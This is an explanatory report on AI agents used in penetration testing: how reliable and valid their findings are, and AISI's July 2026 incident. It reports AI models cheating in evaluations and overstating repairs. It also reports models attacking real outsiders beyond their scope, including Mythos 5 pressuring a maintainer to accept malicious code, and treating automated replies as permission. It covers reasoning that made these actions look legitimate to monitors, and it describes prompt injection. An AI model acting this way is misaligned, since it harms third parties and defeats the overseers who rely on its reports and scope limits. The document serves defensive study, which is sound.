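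The ARTEMIS data only partly support a view often heard from practitioners, that people are better at judging how much a flaw matters to a business. Prins told CyberScoop that AI tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, because they need to understand what an application is for. The better version of ARTEMIS overstated the severity of three of its nine valid findings and understated one. But the professional who came fifth misjudged the severity of five of seven, and another labelled a finding informational when the final rating was critical. Like the agents, these professionals did not know the network. AISI's engineers could correct the models because they knew how the platform worked and why its designers had made certain choices, which outside testers, human or AI, have to learn from the owner.

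The evidence for having people confirm findings is firmer, since the professionals submitted far fewer invalid findings than ARTEMIS did. Conventional software can do some of this work, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, quoted in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, recommends using it instead of trusting a language model. This works best for flaws with an unmistakable effect, which Casey Ellis, founder of HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop are the kind AI tools tend to find. But a flaw in a company's procedure for approving refunds, for example, might produce no error, and someone would have to know the procedure to notice it.

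Adding a person does not always improve the result. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people often held back human-AI teams through poor instructions to the model and gaps in their own knowledge. These teams were competing in capture-the-flag contests, so the finding may not carry over to working networks, but it suggests that a reviewer needs expertise, as AISI also found.

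Explaining findings to owners is the task with the least evidence. ARTEMIS wrote its own reports, and the university fixed all the weaknesses before the paper came out, but the study did not measure how well the IT staff understood the reports or how much help they needed. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also warned that AI findings could overwhelm the staff who have to prioritise, review and fix them, and XBOW said about 45% of its findings were still awaiting resolution.

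## The 400-run study: whether a reported success is real and repeatable

Each agent in the ARTEMIS trial had only one scored run, so a second run might have ranked it differently. Most studies in this field run each model between one and ten times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same target to see how much the results vary.

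### One hundred attempts per model

The target was a machine with three deliberate weaknesses. Its practice web shop had a SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider pass commands to a database. Its remote-login service had an easily guessed password, and its file server, which held a file of login details, was open to anyone. Every model ran in the same harness with the same instructions, which described an authorised test and named the stages and tools. Each run had a limit of 25 steps.

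The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model succeeded. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

| Model | Database | Remote login | File server | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 92 | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 69 | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 69 | 83 | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (2024) | 44 | 42 | 79 | 25 |

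The bar for success was low. An attack on the database counted as a success as soon as a scanning tool reported the flaw, and an attack on the file server counted once the agent had listed its files.

Erdem gives each success rate a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate if the experiment were repeated many times. On the database, Qwen's interval runs from 34.7% to 53.8% and Gemini's from 85.0% to 95.9%. These intervals are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

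With 100 runs, the interval extends about ten percentage points either side of a rate near 50%. With 30 runs, the minimum Erdem recommends, it extends 17 or 18 points, which is precise enough to detect a difference as large as 50% versus 19%, but not a much smaller one. AISI has released optstop, a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Runs differ because a model chooses its words partly at random, and an early difference can change the steps that follow. GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how quickly these differences build up. If a run contains 200 decisions and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way again, about 13% of repeat runs will repeat every decision.

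### What one clean run is worth

Suppose Brackwell's ordering website has a database flaw like the one in Erdem's web shop, and its testers use an agent that finds the flaw in 44% of runs. Each run has a 56% chance of missing it. If the runs are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.56 raised to the number of runs.

| Number of runs | Chance that every run misses the flaw |
|---|---|
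| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

An intruder using the same agent needs only one success and has a 94% chance of getting it within five attempts, although each attempt gives a defender another chance to notice.

Brackwell's directors want to know how likely the flaw is to exist, given that the agent did not find it. If they put the chance at 50% beforehand, one clean run should lower it to 36% (0.28 / 0.78), and five should lower it to about 5%.

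Even this calculation assumes that the directors know the agent's 44% success rate, and for a new system they usually won't. By Erdem's method, one failed run is compatible with any true success rate up to 79%. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 28%, and 100 with up to 3.7%.

Repeating runs also can't reveal a route that an agent never tries. Gemini had the best overall record, but in 100 runs it never tried the login details from the file server on the remote-login service. Claude never did either, while Qwen did so in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49. Brackwell's testers reused a login to get from the file-transfer server to the accounts department. Erdem suggests that the models that reused logins may have had more of the earlier conversation to work from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the harness trimmed GPT-4o-mini's history as much as Claude's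 and Gemini's.

### When one run affects the next

Claude's runs were not independent, meaning that the result of one run could help predict the result of another. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the seven hours of testing, and 91 of 1,135 requests failed, which cut short 39 runs. Claude's success rate on the database fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50.

If failures were independent, Claude's overall failure rate of 31% would give a 3% chance of three misses in a row, and the failure rate in the second half would give about 10%. The real chance in that half was probably higher still, because the failed requests came in clusters.

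An early draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals and reported that Claude had refused in 42% of runs. Erdem withdrew the claim after checking the logs. Every supposed refusal contained the same overload message and arrived in about half a second, much faster than Claude's normal replies. None of the four models persistently refused the task, although the harness was designed to repeat the authorisation if a model refused at the start.

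The overload also affects the ranking. All 58 Claude runs without an overload error succeeded against all three services, compared with 85 of Gemini's 100 runs. Claude's 61% therefore reflects the availability of Anthropic's service as well as the model's skill. The errors bias this rate because it includes the disrupted runs, although Erdem argues that they do not because they had nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

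The runs were also linked in a smaller way, because a scanning tool stored its results and 398 of the 400 runs could reuse results from an earlier run. Erdem estimates that this saved up to 30 seconds per run, but the stored results might also have made it easier for later runs to succeed.

### Successes that come from cheating

In a capture-the-flag task, the flag shows that the model has the right answer but not how it got it, so more runs will not show whether the successes are real.

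AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

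According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). If all of GPT-5.4's attempts had worked and nobody had removed them, they could have raised its score by as much as 14 percentage points. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train each model.

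These rates are minimums, because they come from an automated monitor that can miss cases. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. They know of no successful cheating in their published results, but they could have failed to recognise some.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

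### Benchmarks that a model may have seen before

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, and material about those vulnerabilities may have been public for years. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

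OpenAI was concerned that the models might have already seen the vulnerabilities, so it built a second version from ones disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop of 61 percentage points, because the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. According to OpenAI, the second version has only 20 vulnerabilities, all in V8, the program that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. With so few, a score near 39% could easily be 20 points too high or too low. But 39% is the better guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do on a vulnerability that has just become public, since nobody could have published a solution to it long before.

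The newer version also shows a larger improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, whose score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old version and seven times Sol's on the new one. GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the newer test, so its lower score there does not mean it lacked skill.

### What agents claim and what they have done

An agent may report more than it achieved. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) compared some of these claims with external tests. Agents attacked or repaired flawed programs, including some whose flaws had not been made public. The researchers graded the work with fixed tests they had written, without using a language model as a judge.

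In a sample of records from the programs with unpublished flaws, agents claimed a complete repair 12 times, but nine of those repairs fell short of full credit. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, one of five such claims fell short. Heldt and colleagues call this overstatement and say it does not show that the agents intended to deceive.

Twelve claims are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the method Erdem used, nine out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 91%. A repair that fell short may also have earned partial credit. Because the claims concern repairs, they do not measure how often agents invent weaknesses. ARTEMIS's invalid findings are more direct evidence of that.

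The agents' own checks were not much more reliable. In ten of the records with unpublished flaws, the agent said its repair had passed both security and functionality checks, but seven of those repairs fell short. In one case, an agent wrongly concluded that the program had no vulnerability. It corrected itself after a structured review, but its repair still scored zero.

### What counts as evidence for a finding

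A customer who receives a penetration test report has no flag to check it against. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, September 2026) proposes five requirements that a harness should meet so that a customer can trust the result, and studies them in NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos developed.

| Requirement | What dos Santos tested |
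|---|---|
| Each claim rests on recorded tool output that a check outside the model accepts | Tests of the code, but no measurement of how many findings were right |
| The harness cuts an overstated claim down to what the evidence supports | Tests of the code |
| The severity score reflects the harm the agent demonstrated, with possible harm recorded separately | Tests of the code, but the sample run left the score's inputs blank for all 27 findings |
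| A signed permission sets the scope, and the agent cannot widen it | Six cases, five of which worked as intended |
| The log of actions reveals any tampering | Tests that detected altered, removed and reordered entries; protection against a complete rewrite is only a design |

The sixth permission case exposed a gap in NeuroSploit. It blocked agents from going outside the permitted systems, but if the main target was itself outside them, it scanned the target anyway and logged the action as allowed. At Brackwell, such a harness would keep an agent testing the website away from the warehouse controls, but would scan the controls if an operator entered them as the main target by mistake.

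The evidence requirement can make NeuroSploit miss real flaws. On a practice website known to have a SQL injection flaw, it reported no confirmed findings. Its rule for this type of flaw requires a repeatable difference between the site's normal response and its response to an attack, and the agents stopped before producing one. Dos Santos reports this as a missed flaw and proposes measuring how often it happens on several applications with known weaknesses. The paper also proposes switching off each check in turn to see what it contributes. Neither has been done yet, so the framework is a testable list of requirements that has not been shown to make reports more accurate.

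*Agentic Security*, from August, describes how this problem appeared in practice. Noumi and colleagues assessed ten security tools and built their own platform, Inspectra. In one early failure, an agent's final report described files the agent had never opened, because evidence from earlier in the scan no longer fitted in the model's working memory. Two customers also found that repeated scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings.

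The researchers want a second, independent scorer to check each apparent success. In their example, 50 of 1,000 attempts to get round the safeguards of a language model inside a product really succeed. A scorer that recognises 90% of real successes but also flags 30% of failures will report 45 real successes and 285 false ones, so 14% of its reports are right. If a second scorer then checks those reports, recognising 85% of the real successes and wrongly accepting 10% of the failures, about 38 real successes and 29 false ones remain, and 57% of the remaining reports are right.

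The second scorer also discards about seven real successes, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The gain disappears if both scorers make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model with different instructions might. The percentages in this example are hypothetical. Inspectra still uses a simple rule-based scorer instead of the independent judge, and its developers report no accuracy figures because they have no complete list of the real weaknesses in its targets.

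They also ask for a separate "unscoreable" result when a scorer cannot evaluate an attempt, because many tools record such attempts as failed attacks. If successful attacks are especially likely to produce blocked or incomplete responses, recording them this way makes the target look safer than it is. Erdem's overloaded runs show how easily this kind of confusion arises.

### Which checks still need a person

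NeuroSploit has 27 automatic checks for types of weakness, including one that tests whether one user can read another user's private records. If a type of weakness has no check, the harness marks the finding for review. Software can also compare each target with the agreed scope, look for gaps in the log and repeat an attack to see whether it still works. RangeFactory's tests for hidden objectives work on the same principle, and the San Bernardino review called for independent checks of this kind.

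People still have to write these checks and make sure they measure the right thing. Heldt and colleagues ran 41 checks from one task on different versions of the program. Three security checks correctly failed on the vulnerable version and passed on a repaired one. But seven other checks passed on a version that did not work at all, although a separate test detected that it was broken.

People are also needed where the rules are open to interpretation. An automated monitor can flag a transcript in which a model took an unusual approach, but a person has to decide whether the approach broke the rules or was a legitimate solution the designers had not expected. People also have to judge how much a finding matters, as AISI's engineers did for their own platform.

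### Why "no weakness" is harder to verify

One working attack is enough to demonstrate a weakness, and a second tester can repeat it. A finding of "no weakness" is true only if every possible attack would fail, including those the agent never considered. The agent may also report no weakness because it stopped too soon or one of its tools failed.

In 52 of its 100 runs, Qwen reported that the attack was complete while at least one of the three services was still untouched. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 21 runs. Gemini stopped early in eight runs after a scan suggested the machine was offline. Erdem could recognise these as failures only because the target's weaknesses were known in advance, which is not the case on a customer's network.

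Noumi and colleagues point out that a scanner can also miss weaknesses without anyone noticing if it loses its login partway through and continues as an anonymous visitor. Its results look normal but leave out everything behind the login page. A scan that runs out of time can look complete too. They recommend marking every part of a test that a time limit cut short, so that the customer can tell "tested and found nothing" from "not fully tested".

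Software can remain vulnerable after a defender stops the original attack. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods in which a defender had stopped that attack and the software then stayed unchanged. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other attack still worked, which retesting only the original attack would have missed. Many of the periods came from the same sessions and some involved unfinished repairs, so 18% is not a general failure rate.

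The same caution applies to tests of the models themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

A report of no weaknesses is more useful if the customer knows how often the same agent finds known weaknesses in similar systems. Dos Santos proposes measuring this with at least three runs on each practice application. Three runs would still leave a lot of uncertainty, because an agent that missed a weakness all three times could have a true success rate of up to 56%.

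## The July 2026 incident: agents acting outside the test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's evaluations went outside their practice network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Days earlier, AISI had reported that models cheat in its cyber evaluations, but this time the rule-breaking reached outsiders.

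In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

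| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. The count of nine runs out of 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would act outside the test from a clean start. GPT-5.6 Sol's misuse of an access token was also possible only because another company's agent had left the token in public (OpenAI, 2026).

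### How the test made it possible

None of the agents broke out of AISI's secure environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Evaluators often do this when they want to measure everything a model can do, but the filters might have stopped some of the agents' actions.

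The evaluation had no monitoring specifically for agents leaving its scope. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. This can't be the full explanation, because in some runs the agent had the information it needed and still went outside the scope.

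Finally, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but they set no rules for internet use and did not forbid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, meant to make them act as their developers intend, needed such rules. Brackwell's agreement has a similar gap if it covers the website and office network, excludes the warehouse and never mentions the restaurants that order from Brackwell. A professional tester would still know not to attack the restaurants, because Brackwell cannot authorize attacks on them.

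### A badly specified test or a model that should have known

On one reading, the test was mostly to blame. Almost everything on a range is artificial, so an agent that finds a software project during an exercise has some reason to suspect the designers planted it. Mythos 5 did describe the people it targeted as "personas". It also had an open internet connection, a task that sometimes looked impossible and no explicit ban.

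The other reading is that Mythos 5 had enough information to know better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the most serious run. When a run becomes too long for a model to read at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The original summary described real people as simulated, which carried the agent's mistake into its later work. The recreation replaced that wording with neutral language and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued the run, with another model simulating the results of its actions.

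Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. By the method Erdem used, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%. The count includes runs in which the model only prepared for an attack. Each run began with the attack already under way, so the experiment measures only whether Mythos 5 would stop.

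When the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 directly, with about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it went ahead with the attack when given the same information during the task. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation of the scope to predict whether the agent will stay within it. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions. For three of them, the gap mostly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

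When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking not. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be part of it. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks.

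The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and people are less likely to notice a bad argument when it leads to the right answer. But Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. The link to training is a hypothesis, since the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

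### How other models behaved in simulations

If the test entirely explained the agents' behavior, different models should behave similarly under the same instructions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated challenges for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In most of them, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A language model supplied the result of every action, so the agents could not reach anyone real. The developers' cyber classifiers were off again.

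AISI published the first results on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, which AISI published on 23 October, added Anthropic's models and gave slightly different figures for OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
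|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it predicted that the attack would be too difficult, so a more capable model that decides on the same basis could be more dangerous. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

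Models can identify the simulations as fake, a weakness that affects the two developers' models differently. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a system it classifies as real. Its reasons were not always sound, and it once called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the written scope whether or not the targets were real.

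Anthropic's newer models often flagged the exercise as a possible test of their alignment, so their low rates might come from recognising the test instead of from better behaviour. Mythos 5 flagged a possible test in only 2% of runs.

Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal use of one model. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's output states that nothing is real.

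Changing the instructions also greatly reduced attempts to deliver malicious code. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of scope and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs in which the model made such an attempt fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

At that lower rate of about 8%, an operator who ran the agent ten times would still have a 57% chance of at least one such attempt. The ten scenarios were the worst ones, so this figure does not predict the risk in ordinary tests.

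Both readings of the July incident are partly right. Rates ranged from 0% to 60% under the same kind of instructions, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, even allowing for models that recognised the test. But adding a single sentence prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in the scenarios where it was used, so AISI's omission probably mattered too.

### Asking for permission when nobody is there

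In 82% of runs of the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action, as Brackwell's testers did about the unlisted server. No person was there to answer, and the harness sent a standard message telling the model to continue and use its judgement.

GPT-6 Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating that the message was automated. Many harnesses routinely send such replies to keep an agent from stopping too early, but they are unsuitable for questions about scope. A safer harness would pass these questions to a person and block the action until someone answered.

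GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is the better habit, but it protects no one unless a person with authority receives the question.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing:

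- It controls internet access more tightly. Evaluators now have to justify access instead of granting it by default.
- It monitors evaluations while they run, with tools meant to flag or block actions outside the scope.
- It has reassessed how it designs evaluations and the environments they run in. Its August plans included checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

The internet controls are the most dependable of these for protecting outsiders, because they do not rely on the agent's judgement. They also make the tests less realistic, since human attackers have internet access. AISI also said in August that it was searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

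Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day AISI published its investigation. A few researchers at each organisation had access to the unredacted records. AISI is also sharing them with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The independent review matters because AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic was investigating its own model.

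### Similar incidents elsewhere

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the incident as part of a growing series of disclosures. In a separate incident that July, OpenAI's models took unauthorised action against the AI company Hugging Face. In tests run by Irregular, a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

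Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. These models had better reason to think their targets were simulated than Mythos 5 had at AISI.

One of the four cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A company that buys an automated test can rarely search on this scale, so it has more reason to prevent such actions or catch them as they happen.

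### When the target misleads the agent

An agent can also leave the scope because of text it reads on the target system. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the target's contents as text, and it may follow the contents as if they were instructions. Planting text for a model to follow in this way is called prompt injection.

Suppose an earlier intruder has left a note on Brackwell's file-transfer server saying that the test now includes the warehouse controls. A human tester would call Brackwell to check, but an agent that accepts an automated message as permission might also accept the note and stop the conveyor belts.

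Planted text could also lead an agent to leave a weakness out of its report or send the customer's data to someone else. Or it might give false information without any instructions, like the decoy key that caught an authorised agent in Ghifiardi's trials.

The messages that agents left for one another during the July incident are a related case. They came from another agent working on the same challenge rather than from a saboteur, but they still influenced what later agents did outside the range. An agent with long-term memory could carry such an influence into other tests, as one study in the San Bernardino review found with a malicious web page.

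This is a good reason to enforce the scope outside the model. A network rule that blocks the warehouse controls works whatever the agent has read. Such a barrier also needs testing, because NeuroSploit's had a gap.

### Who authorises, supervises and answers for a test

An autonomous test still needs permission from the owner of every system it may touch. AISI could authorise attacks on its own range, but not on users of GitHub, the platform that hosted the open-source project. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Someone also has to decide whether a test justifies internet access or disabled safeguards. OpenAI is reviewing how it and outside evaluators make these decisions, including how they agree on a test's scope and the conditions for stopping it.

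The written limits should cover actions as well as systems. Brackwell's agreement could specify whether an agent may create accounts, contact people or publish anything, and forbid any action it does not list. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. It recommends giving agents few permissions and short-lived credentials that are easy to cancel.

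People then have to supervise the run, but watching every agent, as Lin and colleagues did, becomes expensive when an organisation runs a hundred tests that each last many hours. Automated monitoring can reduce the work if it checks the agent's actions rather than relying only on its explanations. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

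The person supervising a run needs the authority and the means to stop it immediately, without first convincing a manager. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should test their emergency shutdown in advance. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and to contact the people and organisations affected.

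People or organisations must also bear legal responsibility, because an agent cannot sign an agreement or compensate anyone. AISI's account does not discuss who would have been liable if the malicious code had harmed someone. Those liable could include the organisation running the test, the model's developer and the harness's supplier, and the answer may depend on the country and the contracts. Even if an agent does all the testing, Brackwell should ask for a named team leader, as in an ordinary test, and settle in the contract who pays if the agent harms a third party.
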